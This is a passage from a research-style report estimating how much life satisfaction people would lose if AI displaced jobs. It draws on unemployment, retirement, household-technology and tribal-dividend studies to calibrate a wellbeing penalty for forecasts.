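Since the unemployment happened decades earlier, Clark and Lepinteur could not compare each person with their own past. They tried to get around this by using the unemployment of other people from the same country, sex, education level and age group to predict whether each person had been unemployed. One person's temperament cannot affect everyone else's unemployment. This method gave a larger scar, 0.29. But a generation that left school in a deep recession may have suffered in other ways too, from lower pay to delayed marriage. The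 0.29 would include these effects, so the smaller figures are safer.

On the 0–10 life satisfaction scale, a scar of 0.14 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point, and the scar from a single spell would be about 0.12 points. This conversion is rough because the twelve questions do not measure life satisfaction. A person whose life satisfaction is 0.8 points lower during two years of unemployment loses 1.6 point-years, but a scar of only 0.12 points that lasted thirty years would add another 3.6.

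The accounting formula omits scars because it includes only people who are unemployed at the date of the forecast. In the extreme scenario, 4.9 more adults in every hundred are unemployed in 2030. Suppose that for each of them, two others have lost a job because of AI and found another. The scars of these re-employed people, at 0.12 points each, would lower the national average by about 0.012 points.

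### Life satisfaction and mental health

The 29 studies that Gedikli and colleagues reviewed were published between 1990 and 2020 and cover several European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia. Across 11 samples, unemployed people's life satisfaction was 0.25 standard deviations lower than employed people's, and in the four samples that measured change over time it fell by 0.28 standard deviations. Multiplied by 1.94, the Gallup standard deviation for rich countries, that fall is about 0.54 points, half the size of the fall among West German men in the 1980s.

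The effect of unemployment varies widely around the average. Gedikli and colleagues estimate that 80% of true effects on life satisfaction lie between a loss of 0.61 standard deviations and a gain of 0.11. Excluding two studies with very large samples, one of them Luo's, increases the average effect across all measures of wellbeing from 0.32 to 0.38. The effect was larger in Europe, at 0.41, than in the United States, Canada and Australia, at 0.25. This is some reason to use a lower δ in forecasts for the United States than in forecasts for Germany.

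Gedikli and colleagues estimate the effect of unemployment on mental health at 0.22 standard deviations. A later review, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025), combined 38 studies that followed people over time and found that unemployed people had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress, by a similar 0.19 standard deviations. Finding a job reduced symptoms by 0.19 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on the method. Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

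Life satisfaction falls more clearly than the other measures, although these averages differ only slightly. The difference is larger in the studies of mood, where some people felt worse after losing their jobs and others felt better. Lawes and colleagues' finding of no immediate change in mood or meaning is too imprecise to rule out a real fall. People's ratings of their mood over the past week fell by 5.1 points out of 100, slightly more than life satisfaction did, with an interval from a loss of 11.7 to a gain of 1.5.

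### Who loses most

Unemployment lowers men's wellbeing more than women's in almost every study. In Germany the first-year loss was 0.99 points for men and 0.55 for women, and Gedikli and colleagues found an effect on life satisfaction of 0.80 standard deviations for men and 0.52 for women. Both of the latter figures exceed the overall estimate of 0.25 because they come from a different, smaller set of samples, so only their ratio is useful here. The German data end in 2003, and Gedikli and colleagues cite more recent research in which the gap has narrowed, so a forecast for the 2030s that assumes women lose only half as much as men could be out of date.

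Studies disagree about whether the loss grows as unemployment continues. Gedikli and colleagues found a loss of 0.76 standard deviations among people who had been unemployed for more than a year or two, more than twice the average for all unemployed people. Clark and colleagues found that the loss did not grow. The difference probably comes from who remains unemployed. If less satisfied people take longer to find work, the long-term unemployed will look worse off when compared with other people, even if nobody's satisfaction falls further after the first year. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same people over time, so their result is the better guide.

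Clark and Lepinteur found that past unemployment left a larger scar on more educated retirees (0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for the less educated), perhaps because they had expected more from their careers. Gedikli and colleagues found no significant difference by education or age while people were unemployed, but they had only 11 to 15 samples to test this with. If AI mainly displaces office workers and professionals, the scars could be somewhat deeper than past averages suggest.

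Individuals differ much more than these groups do. According to IZA World of Labor's review, nearly half of the Germans who moved from a job into unemployment reported no fall in satisfaction, and about 5% lost five points or more. The average fall was 1.2 points, so those who reported a loss must have lost more than two points on average. The national average would be the same if everybody lost a little, but a government would need to respond differently.

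People who leave the labour force also lose less than the unemployed. West German men who moved from a job to being neither employed nor registered as unemployed lost 0.40 points, a third of what newly unemployed men lost. Clark and colleagues found that men outside the labour force were 0.23 points less satisfied than employed men, but found no gap for women. Many people outside the labour force are retired, studying or looking after children, often by choice. People who give up looking for work after many failed applications are probably closer to the unemployed, so forecasters should not apply the smaller figures to them just because official statistics no longer count them as unemployed.

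### A low, middle and high δ

To compare the estimates, we need to remove the income effect from those that still contain it. For the table, we assume that household income falls by 45%, the middle of the German range. At a β of 0.4, this lowers wellbeing by 0.24 points.

| | δ | How it was derived |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | Gedikli and colleagues: 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30. Clark and colleagues, women in the first year: 0.55 − 0.24 = 0.31 |
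| Middle | 0.5 | Oparina and colleagues: 0.45, with income already held constant. Clark and colleagues, average of men and women in the first year: 0.77 − 0.24 = 0.53 |
| High | 0.9 | Winkelmann and Winkelmann, men: 1.09 − 0.24 = 0.85. Clark and colleagues, men in the first year: 0.99 if their income adjustment is taken at face value |

The monthly data support the middle value. Lawes and colleagues' immediate fall of 0.47 leaves out the decline in the year before unemployment, which Clark and colleagues put at about 0.25. Adding the two and subtracting 0.24 for income gives 0.48. The agreement is partly luck, given how wide the interval around the 0.47 is, but it still provides some support because the figures come from different surveys and methods.

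The low value is cautious because some of the studies that Gedikli and colleagues combined had already adjusted for income, so subtracting 0.24 from their average removes income's effect twice for those studies. It also allows for Luo's finding and for the smaller effects outside Europe. The high value applies the effect of unemployment on West German men in the 1980s and 1990s to everyone. Men there generally expected to support a family, so the high value would suit a forecast for a society that values paid work as highly as theirs did.

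A forecaster who changes β for individuals has to change δ too. With β at 0.7, a 45% fall in income lowers wellbeing by 0.42 points instead of 0.24, and Clark and colleagues' estimate of δ in the middle row drops from 0.53 to 0.35. Raising β while keeping δ at 0.5 would overstate the total loss from unemployment measured in the surveys.

With the central values of 0.4 for β and 0.5 for δ, a person who lost their job would need about 3.5 times their previous household income to be as satisfied as before. They would need about twice that previous income if δ were 0.3, and more than nine times if δ were 0.9.

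## Judging which causes of the loss would remain under AI

If AI ended much of the work and governments shared the income, many people would be jobless but well-off, and nobody would blame them for being out of work. Some causes of the loss that δ measures might then disappear while others remained, so a forecaster needs to know how much each contributes.

### What a job provides besides pay

The best-known account of what people lose besides pay when they are out of work is a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, leaving most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published it in 1933. The villagers had more free time but did less with it. For example, they borrowed fewer library books, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a structure for the day, regular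 activity, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, and status and identity.

Unemployment in Marienthal was widespread and nobody's fault, but neither fact seems to have made it easier to bear. According to *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?* (Oesch and Lipps, 2013), the 1933 study of the village suggests that an unemployment crisis does more damage to a community the more people it affects and the longer it lasts. However, the villagers were also very poor, so we can't infer from Marienthal how they would have coped on a good income.

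Loneliness is one of the easier parts of Jahoda's list to measure. *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness* (Friehe and Pfeifer, 2025) used 22,884 interviews from the German panel in 2013 and 2017, when participants reported how often they missed company, felt left out or felt isolated. After adjusting for income, health, personality, number of friends and other differences, the paper found that unemployed people were lonelier than employed people and 0.64 points less satisfied with their lives. Also adjusting for loneliness reduced the gap in satisfaction to 0.51, so loneliness would explain about 20% of the loss.

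That share is uncertain. It rises to 27% when Friehe and Pfeifer enter the three answers separately. It falls to 14% when they follow the same people from 2013 to 2017, though only 164 of those people moved into or out of unemployment. The method also assumes that loneliness makes people dissatisfied, but dissatisfaction may also make them feel lonely.

If many people were out of work, unemployed people would have more company during the day. Friehe and Pfeifer found that the gap in loneliness between unemployed and employed people was smaller in German states with higher unemployment, although the gap in life satisfaction was not. Structure and purpose might be harder to replace. Unemployed people in the sample were less likely than employed people to do sport at least once a month (33% against 56%) or to volunteer (10% against 22%). Money and education probably explain some of the difference,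 but free time alone does not seem to lead people to build a new routine.

### Breaking a norm

Unemployment may also hurt because other people expect adults of working age to have a job, and because the unemployed expect it of themselves. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed a model of identity that divides wellbeing into two parts:

**Wellbeing = value of goods and free time + value of living up to what one's group expects**

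Someone who loses a job but keeps the same income gains free time, which raises the first part. The second part falls and stays low as long as the person belongs to a group whose members are expected to work. This could explain why people do not get used to unemployment. It also implies that unemployment should hurt less where that expectation is weaker.

In *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, Clark (2003) used seven years of British panel data and found that unemployed people had higher wellbeing when more people in their region were unemployed, and when their partner or others in their household were. The pattern was much stronger for men. The household result may be partly because unemployed partners can keep each other company during the day.

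Oesch and Lipps repeated the regional test with German data from 1984 to 2010 and Swiss data from 2000 to 2010. The German data are the better test because unemployment in the German states ranged from 2.3% to 22.4% and the panel recorded 8,310 moves into unemployment, compared with 330 in Switzerland. Between 2000 and 2005, unemployment was below 6% in Bavaria and above 16% in Saxony, yet people who lost their jobs became about 10% less satisfied in both states. In the full analysis, each extra percentage point of regional unemployment reduced unemployed men's loss of satisfaction by 0.006 points, which could be chance, and increased unemployed women's loss by 0.017 points.

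High unemployment could weaken the norm and still leave unemployed people no happier, because it also makes jobs harder to find. Oesch and Lipps tried to separate these effects by adding the unemployment rate in each person's industry, which should reflect job prospects more than the regional rate does, while the regional rate should better reflect neighbours' attitudes. They still found that unemployment hurt people no less in high-unemployment regions.

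The identity model has better support from studies that measure the norm more directly. IZA World of Labor's review describes Swiss research in which unemployed people lost more satisfaction in municipalities where voters took a harder line on unemployment benefits. In data from 82 countries, the wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people was larger in mainly Protestant countries, which researchers take as a sign of a stronger work ethic. In the German panel in 2012, the gap was larger among people who said a successful career mattered to them.

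So the norm matters, but a rise in unemployment does not reliably weaken it. Oesch and Lipps review Swedish evidence suggesting that the wish to work also survives long unemployment. In that evidence, 66% of the long-term unemployed said they would work after a big lottery win, compared with 63% of people who had been unemployed for less time. A forecaster should therefore not lower δ just because unemployment reaches 10% or 20%, though no study covers a modern country where most adults have no job.

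Job loss doesn't seem to hurt much less when it is clearly not the worker's fault. Friehe and Pfeifer found that people whose firm had closed since the start of the previous year were 0.49 points less satisfied than others, while people whose employer had laid them off were 0.35 points less satisfied. The sample had only 126 closures, so the difference could be chance, but if blame had a strong effect, the people who were laid off should have been less satisfied than those whose firm had closed.

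### Retiring from unemployment

When unemployed people retire, they are no longer expected to work, but little else in their lives changes. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used the German panel to follow 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment and 2,115 who retired from a job.

| Average life satisfaction | Last interview before retiring | First interview after retiring |
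|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

*Source: Hetschko and colleagues.*

The long-term unemployed gained 0.35 points and kept the gain in the following years. Their incomes rose by 6%, which would add only 0.02 points at a β of 0.4. Their health improved slightly, but so did the health of people who had retired from a job. Many of the long-term unemployed had little choice about when to retire, because German rules required people on means-tested benefits to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. In the 2014 version of the study, Hetschko and colleagues report a larger gain among people whose retirement was outside their control, which makes it more likely that retiring caused the improvement.

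Even after retiring, the formerly unemployed were about 0.7 points less satisfied than other retirees. Most of that gap seems to predate their unemployment. Those of them who still had a job three years before retiring averaged 6.31 at that time, compared with 7.29 for the other retirees. When Hetschko and colleagues compared each person with their own past, the two groups did not differ significantly after retirement. Clark and Lepinteur, by contrast, found scars when they compared different retirees with each other.

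In 2011, Hetschko and colleagues concluded that breaking the social norm to work was the only cause of unemployment's lasting harm. They reasoned that lost structure and social contact cannot matter much in the long run, because unemployed people's life satisfaction recovers when they retire, even though retirement restores neither. By 2014 they claimed only that lost identity explains the harm "at least to some extent", which fits the evidence better.

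People who retired also moved from a benefit that officials could review to a pension for life, and they no longer had to look for work. Those who had been looking for a job in the four weeks before their last interview gained another 0.43 points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Part of the improvement may therefore come from relief from searching and worrying.

The unemployed in this study were also about 60, an age when many people have stopped working. Being unemployed just before retirement lowered men's satisfaction by 0.29 points, less than half the 0.64 they lost in earlier spells of unemployment. The norm may already have weakened for them, and a 35-year-old would have a larger loss to recover from. Among people with no earlier unemployment, men gained 0.35 points on retiring and women gained 0.05. This difference is consistent with a norm that affects men more,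 but it does not explain why unemployment lowered women's satisfaction.

These results suggest that under AI, an official and permanent status outside work, with a secure income, could remove a large part of δ. But people respect retirees partly for their decades of work. A 25-year-old who has never had a job might not get the same respect, or feel entitled to it.

### How the days feel

The diary interviews by Knabe and colleagues found that employed and unemployed people had equal average mood over the day, which suggests that unemployment does not hurt mainly by leaving people idle and bored. If employed people kept their timetables but, outside work, felt the way unemployed people do during each activity, their average mood would fall by 0.45 points, from 4.23 to 3.78, on a scale from −10 to 10. Unemployed people's different use of time adds 0.46 points, which cancels the loss. They spent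 an hour and 42 minutes a day socialising, compared with 53 minutes for the employed, and they had no working hours to get through. On Sundays, when most employed people are free too, the unemployed felt worse.

American research is less reassuring. Krueger and Mueller (2012), in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, found that unemployed people were sadder than employed people during the same kinds of activity. Even with their extra leisure, they were also sadder over an average day. In a New Jersey survey that followed unemployed people over time, their sadness dropped abruptly when they started a job. Krueger and Mueller (2011), in *Job Search, Emotional Well-Being, and Job Finding*, interviewed 6,025 unemployed people every week for up to 24 weeks in 2009 and 2010. Those interviewed grew unhappier the longer they were out of work, but they were looking for jobs just after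 a financial crisis.

The studies differ partly because they measure different feelings. Knabe and colleagues averaged four good and four bad emotions, while the American result is mainly about sadness. According to Lawes and colleagues, Krueger and Mueller found similar levels of happiness, stress and tiredness in employed and unemployed people. Using British diaries, Hoang and Knabe's *Time use, unemployment, and well-being* again found that unemployed people enjoyed most activities less but spent more of their time on enjoyable ones. Unemployed people are probably sadder, and their free time makes up for some or all of it.

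This counts against boredom as the main cause of lower life satisfaction, but not against a lost sense of purpose. Lawes and colleagues cite diary studies in which people rated work as more meaningful than many other activities, even when they did not find it pleasant. Someone could therefore enjoy a day without work and still miss doing something that mattered.

Under shared abundance, mood would probably hold up better than life satisfaction. People would keep the extra free time, and their friends would be free too. They would also not have to look for a job, which the unemployed Germans rated lowest of all their activities. More money might reduce the sadness, since the unemployed households in the German study lived on 888 euros a month and the employed ones on 2,974.

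### Worry about money and the future

δ excludes the effect of lower current income but still includes worry about future finances, which can differ between people with the same income today. In the German panel in 2012, 51.3% of unemployed people had "great worries" about their finances, compared with 17.3% of employed people. A secure income might remove this worry.

Luo's work with the German panel gives a rough idea of how much the fear matters. As Friehe and Pfeifer report it, Luo found that among people with the same household income, the unemployed were 0.56 points less satisfied with their lives. Adjusting for satisfaction with finances as well reduced the gap to 0.38. Feelings about money would therefore explain about a third of the loss that remains after adjusting for income. That is probably an overestimate, because people who are unhappy for other reasons also tend to be unhappy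 about money.

People also worry about being out of work in the future. Lawes and colleagues cite a study by Knabe and Rätzel in which unemployed people with good job prospects were more satisfied than employed people who thought they would probably lose their jobs. In other research, Knabe and Rätzel found that people who had once been unemployed were less satisfied mainly because they feared it would happen again.

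A guaranteed payment could remove the fear of poverty if people trusted it to last, but it could not improve their chances of finding a job, which AI might lower permanently. It is unclear whether worse job prospects would make unemployed people less satisfied. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that hoping for a job keeps them dissatisfied, because they go on judging themselves as workers until they retire. If so, losing all prospect of a job might hurt badly at first, but less once people had stopped expecting to work.

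### Would prosperity make up for lost jobs?

In the blog post *You don't want luxury unemployment*, Said (2026) argues that it would not, starting from the premise that unemployed people lose satisfaction almost entirely for reasons other than money. The evidence supports this premise. In *Unemployment*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann put the non-financial share of the loss at 85% to 93%.

But breaking a norm and fearing the future are also non-financial causes. The German data separate the effect of money from everything else, but they do not show how much of the rest comes from idleness or lost purpose, which Said blames, and how much comes from causes that AI might remove. They also cover people who became poorer, so we cannot use them to predict how people would feel if they lost their jobs and became much richer. Doubling one person's household income would offset more than half of a δ of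 0.5, though it would offset less if everyone's income doubled.

Said also thinks that AI will take jobs from the people who suffer most without them. In a 1994 study by Clark, unemployment raised the rate of poor wellbeing by 100% among highly educated people and by 77% among the least educated. Friehe and Pfeifer's newer data also show a larger loss for graduates (0.80 points) than for others (0.51), although the evidence for a difference is weak. Oesch and Lipps offer two explanations. Graduates may feel more pressure to have a career, which could ease if the norm changed, or they may have more rewarding jobs, in which case the loss would remain.

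Said argues that joblessness would still reduce satisfaction if everyone were jobless, because people who stop work voluntarily lose 64% as much satisfaction as those who stop involuntarily. The figure matches Winkelmann and Winkelmann's comparison of West German men who left their jobs by choice with men who did not. But all of these men were unemployed afterwards, so other people still expected them to find work. Men who left the labour force altogether lost much less. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence about a society that no longer expects people to work.

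The retirement results are the best evidence for the opposite view, that a changed norm would remove much of the harm. But the norm is hard to change. In Saxony, years of unemployment above 16% did not make job loss easier to bear. Retirement has a recognised place in life because laws set an age for it, pensions pay for it and most people expect to reach it. People who lose their jobs to AI at 40 have nothing comparable. Said's pessimism therefore seems right for the early years, while the opposite view is more plausible for a later society where most people have never expected to have a job.

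### How to adjust δ

To turn this into numbers, we can divide δ into three parts. Worry about money gets 0.3, based on Luo's results. Lost contact and structure get 0.2, based on the loneliness estimate. The remaining 0.5 covers the norm and anything the studies leave unexplained, such as lost purpose. A forecaster then judges how much of each part would remain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

**Adjusted δ = δ × (0.3 × worry + 0.2 × isolation + 0.5 × norm)**

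| Scenario | Worry | Isolation | Norm | Multiplier | δ if it starts at 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest and substantial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.90 |
| Extreme, wages only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.90 |
| Extreme, income shared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.26 / 0.43 / 0.77 |
| Work ends, norm unchanged | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 / 0.30 / 0.54 |
| Work ends, norm mostly gone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.18 |

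The shares are rough because loneliness, money worries and shame overlap, and their estimates come from different studies. The values for how much of each cause remains are judgements. In the extreme scenario with shared income, half the money worry remains because people might doubt that a new payment would last. Isolation halves when most people stop working because friends and neighbours are free as well. In the last row, a fifth of the norm part remains to allow for people who miss the purpose that work gave them.

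The norm stays at 1 in the extreme scenario because unemployment of 11.9% is well within the range that Oesch and Lipps studied. Their estimates imply that eight extra percentage points of unemployment would raise an unemployed woman's loss by about 0.14 points and lower a man's by 0.05. The average change is small enough to ignore.

If most people who lose their jobs are graduates, δ could be about 1.2 times as large, the ratio of graduates' loss to the average loss in Friehe and Pfeifer's data. The evidence for that difference is weak, so this adjustment is better used as a check on the forecast than as part of the main estimate.

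A forecaster who accepts the 2011 conclusion of Hetschko and colleagues would set δ to zero in the last row, and one who agrees with Said would leave it at 0.5 even after work ends. For 2030, the norm should stay at 1. After that, a forecaster could reasonably move towards the last row if surveys showed the norm weakening, with more people saying that a career was unimportant to them and a narrower gap in satisfaction between people with and without jobs.

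## Learning from people who have income without a job

No country has yet let most of its adults live well without a job, so forecasters cannot directly observe how much of δ would remain once work ended. The closest cases are people whose income does not depend on a job of their own: retirees, housewives in the decades when machines took over much of their work, and members of communities that share the profits of a casino or an oil field.

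### Ordinary retirement

Retired people usually have a secure income, and nobody expects them to look for a job. The long-term unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they retired were leaving a status they disliked. People who retire from a job, as most do, are a better guide to what happens when someone simply stops working.

Simple comparisons suggest that stopping work reduces people's sense of purpose. In a survey of 558 people in Hawaii, Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, found that fully retired people had less purpose than workers, though partly retired people did not. But illness can cause both retirement and a loss of purpose.

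*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) uses pension rules to get around this problem. Americans can claim a reduced state pension at 62 and a full one between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born, and many retire at those ages. Turning 62 should affect a person's sense of purpose only through retirement, so retirement is probably the cause of any jump in average purpose at that age. Dividing that jump by the jump in the share of people who are retired gives the average effect on those who retired because of the rules. Reaching 62 raised the retired share by 17 percentage points, so a jump of 0.05 standard deviations in average purpose, for example, would mean an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations for these people.

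The data came from 8,113 Americans who rated seven statements about purpose from 1 to 6, up to three times between 2006 and 2016. The answer changes sign as the method improves:

| Comparison | Effect of retirement on purpose, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retired people and workers at one date, adjusted for age | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| The same person before and after retiring | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
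| The same person, using only retirement due to pension rules | +0.32 | 0.07 to 0.57 |

*Source: Yemiscigil and colleagues.*

A gain of 0.32 standard deviations is about 0.3 points on the 1–6 scale, or 0.6 points when rescaled to 0–10. The estimate was 0.37 for people retired for up to four years and 0.20 for those retired for four to eight, and the lower figure could be due to chance.

The people who retired at 62 because of the rules were 36% less likely than the whole sample to have a degree and 44% less likely to have been very satisfied with their jobs. Stevenson reasonably cites the study as evidence that lower-income workers gain purpose when they retire, but Yemiscigil and colleagues did not estimate the effect separately for professionals, who may gain less or lose purpose. In *Heterogeneous associations of retirement with health and behaviors*, Sato and Noguchi (2025) did a similar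 analysis of 106,927 people aged 50 to 70 in 35 countries. They found that retirement improved people's rating of their own health, and that the effect did not differ by education or type of job. That is some evidence that graduates benefit too, although health is only one part of wellbeing.

Life satisfaction changes little when people retire, and in most studies it rises slightly. Hansson, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Retirement as risk or relief?*, surveyed 5,913 Swedes in their sixties every year from 2015 to 2023, as most of them retired. Retiring fully raised life satisfaction by about 0.12 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on the 0–10 scale. In Germany, *Historical and Cross-Country Differences in Life Satisfaction Across Retirement* found a short-term change of 0.10 points for people who retired in 2001, which could be due to chance. Results from China conflict. *Does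 Retirement Make People Happier?* used pension ages and found a large gain from retiring, while *Research on the impact of delayed retirement on the subjective wellbeing* found that people who retired late were about 3 percentage points more likely to report high wellbeing. Healthier people may choose to work longer, which could explain the second result.

In the Swedish survey, wellbeing followed the moment when people began to think of themselves as retirees slightly more closely than the moment when they claimed a pension or stopped working. This fits the idea that a recognised identity matters, and so it supports the explanation that unemployment hurts because it breaks a norm. However, people gained less if they had no choice about when they retired or if they had liked their jobs. Only 6% of the retirees reported having no choice at all, whereas most people who lost a job to AI would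 have none.

The evidence supports forecasting a δ close to zero for people in their sixties who receive a pension when AI replaces them. If a third of those who lost their jobs in the scenario where work ends were in that position and lost nothing, and the others each lost 0.30 points (the middle estimate if the norm is unchanged), the average loss would be 0.20 points. The studies offer little help in estimating the loss for a 30-year-old.

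### Housewives and household machines

In the twentieth century, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food replaced much of women's housework. Women did not lose income, because most of the family's money came from their husbands' wages. Stevenson treats this as an early case of technology replacing people's work without making them poorer.

Household appliances did not give women much free time at first, because families came to expect cleaner houses, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together did by the early 2010s. Much of this work was no longer necessary, and many women felt that it had lost its point. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963). She proposed that women keep the machines and find other sources of purpose, such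 as education, public life and paid jobs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century.

This history suggests that finding new roles can take a long time, but it is weak evidence about life satisfaction. Friedan described what women told her, and nobody measured whether women with washing machines were less satisfied than women without them. Many women also had little money of their own and faced legal barriers to independence, so machines may have been only a small part of their unhappiness. The main way out was paid work, which full automation would remove. Germaine Greer saw a problem with that way out, saying she had not fought to free women from vacuum cleaners to put them on Hoover's board.

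Surveys of later decades do not show that paid work solved the problem. Stevenson and Wolfers found in 2009 that American women's reported happiness had fallen since the 1970s, although their pay and opportunities had improved. Marinescu points out that it fell among both working and stay-at-home mothers, so having a job cannot fully explain the decline. She suggests that new norms required women to succeed in both career and family. Rescaling could produce the same pattern, because a woman who expected more from life in 1990 than her mother had in 1960 might rate an equally good life lower.

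Either way, a forecast based only on income and employment would have predicted that women's wellbeing would rise rather than fall, since both their incomes and their employment rose. Social norms could also become more demanding under AI, for example if people without jobs felt pressure to be exceptional parents or artists.

The German panel is more encouraging, since women outside the labour force were as satisfied as employed women, although men outside it were less satisfied than employed men. Looking after a home has been a respected role for women much more than for men. But many of these women had chosen to be outside the labour force, unlike people who would lose their jobs to AI.

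### Communities that share casino or oil money

Some Native American tribes pay each member a share of the profits from a casino. These payments are permanent and do not depend on work, so they resemble a dividend from AI more closely than a lottery prize or a two-year cash trial does. However, most are far too small to live on.

The best-studied case is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which opened a casino in 1996 and has since paid every member at least $5,000 a year on average. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with local children that began four years before the casino opened, which allowed the researchers to adjust for earlier differences between families. At ages 25 to 30, the Cherokee participants had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety and half as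 many symptoms of depression as others from the area, but their social relationships were no better.

These are large effects, but the families were poor. Their average income before the casino was about $16,000, so the payments would have raised the income of a household with two Cherokee parents by more than half. The cash may not explain all of the improvement, because the tribe spent the other half of its casino profits on the community, including health care, education and housing. Children who were younger when the payments began had fewer symptoms as adults, but they had also benefited from better services for longer. Children with two Cherokee parents at home did better than those with one, which is better evidence for an effect of cash because their households received twice as much money and had the same services.

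Akee and Simeonova (2023), in *Economic Development, Unearned Income and Mortality*, used American health insurance records from 1999 to 2018 to study people living on or near reservations. Death rates were lower where tribes paid dividends. The difference was largest among Native American women, at about 9%. Death rates were also lower among neighbours who were not tribal members and received no payment. They may have benefited from members' local spending, but something else these places had in common could also explain the difference.

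Neither study measures life satisfaction or shows what happens when people stop working. The Cherokee payments did not reduce how much parents worked, so the families had extra money as well as jobs. These results suggest that the gain from income may include better mental health for children, which a survey of adults at the time of the payments would miss.

The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community in Minnesota is much closer to a world without work than the Swedish lottery winners, who mostly kept their jobs. According to MinnPost's *Before, we were invisible* (2017), a 2004 divorce case revealed that one member received $84,000 a month from the tribe. In 2012 the tribe's chairman put unemployment at 99.2% and called it "entirely voluntary". Nearly all members seem to have stopped working once they had enough money. Neither figure measures their life satisfaction. A survey of the community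 could test whether a rich group that shares its wealth and mostly doesn't work reports lower life satisfaction, although its members still live in a country where most adults work.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. The dividend did not significantly reduce employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that some people worked less, but that residents' local spending created jobs for others. Spending from an AI dividend might not create jobs for people if machines could do the new work too.

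The dividend is also too small to tell us much about wellbeing. It averaged about 1,500 dollars a person in the years that *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* covers. A family of four with an income of 80,000 dollars would receive 6,000 dollars, which at a β of 0.4 would raise life satisfaction by about 0.03 points. According to *New ISER report* (Saport, 2019), researchers still knew little about the dividend's effect on general welfare after 37 years of payments. In a survey published by the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, 81% of Alaskans agreed that the dividend improved their quality of life. But people who receive a popular payment have a reason to praise it, and their answers do not show how large the improvement is.

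*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares future AI workers to the migrants in resource-rich Qatar, who make up about 94% of the workforce. It compares humans to Qatar's citizens, who can retire at 50 and receive minimum pensions of more than 5,700 dollars a month. The comparison shows that a small group can live well on other people's labour. It is less useful for estimating δ, because some citizens still have jobs (they make up the other 6% of the workforce) and the paper presents no data on how satisfied citizens are.

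### Meaning, religion and volunteering

Life satisfaction could stay high in a rich society without work even if people's sense of meaning declined. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) uses Gallup surveys from 132 countries that asked people whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Rich countries had much higher life satisfaction, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning.

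Religion explains at least part of the difference. People in poor countries are more religious, and Stevenson reports that the link between low income and meaning disappears after adjusting for religiosity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* goes further and describes people losing meaning as their countries grow richer and less religious. However, the study compared countries rather than following them over time, so it cannot show that growth reduces meaning. A country that is already rich might also have little religious belief left to lose if AI made it richer.

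Since 2024, a Japanese government survey has asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much *ikigai* (what makes life worth living) they feel. Ikigai rises with income, but much less than life satisfaction does. It is more closely connected with volunteering and community activities. As Stevenson concludes, income alone does little to make life meaningful, and people need respected roles, such as parent, neighbour, coach or volunteer.

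We should be cautious about concluding that more volunteering would replace the meaning people get from work. The Japanese data do not separate cause from effect, and people who already feel a strong purpose may be more likely to volunteer. Unemployed Germans volunteered less than employed ones, despite their free time.

Marinescu agrees with Stevenson that people can have a good life without a job, but is less confident that they will. She draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that ending human work creates two problems. The first is severance. If machines produce everything that matters, people's own efforts no longer change the world, and they lose their sense of achievement. The second is a loss of moral agency, since people have fewer chances to give others something of value. Marinescu adds that wages push people towards useful activity,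 while nothing similar would push them towards their ikigai.

Her example of someone who avoids both problems is Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care. She argues that his attitude gives his life meaning, whatever the job. But other people need clean toilets, so his work also makes a difference to them. If a robot cleaned them better, Hirayama could keep his attitude, but his work would no longer make that difference, which is the loss that worries Danaher.

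The American retirement study provides a partial test of the severance argument. One of the seven statements on its scale, scored in reverse, was "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me". People who retired because of pension rules scored higher on the scale as a whole, even though they no longer contributed to the economy through paid work, so leaving a job does not seem to cause severance automatically. But retired people can still help their families and communities in ways that machines cannot yet match, so severance might appear only if AI also became better at caring, teaching and giving advice.

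### The precedent of childhood and old age

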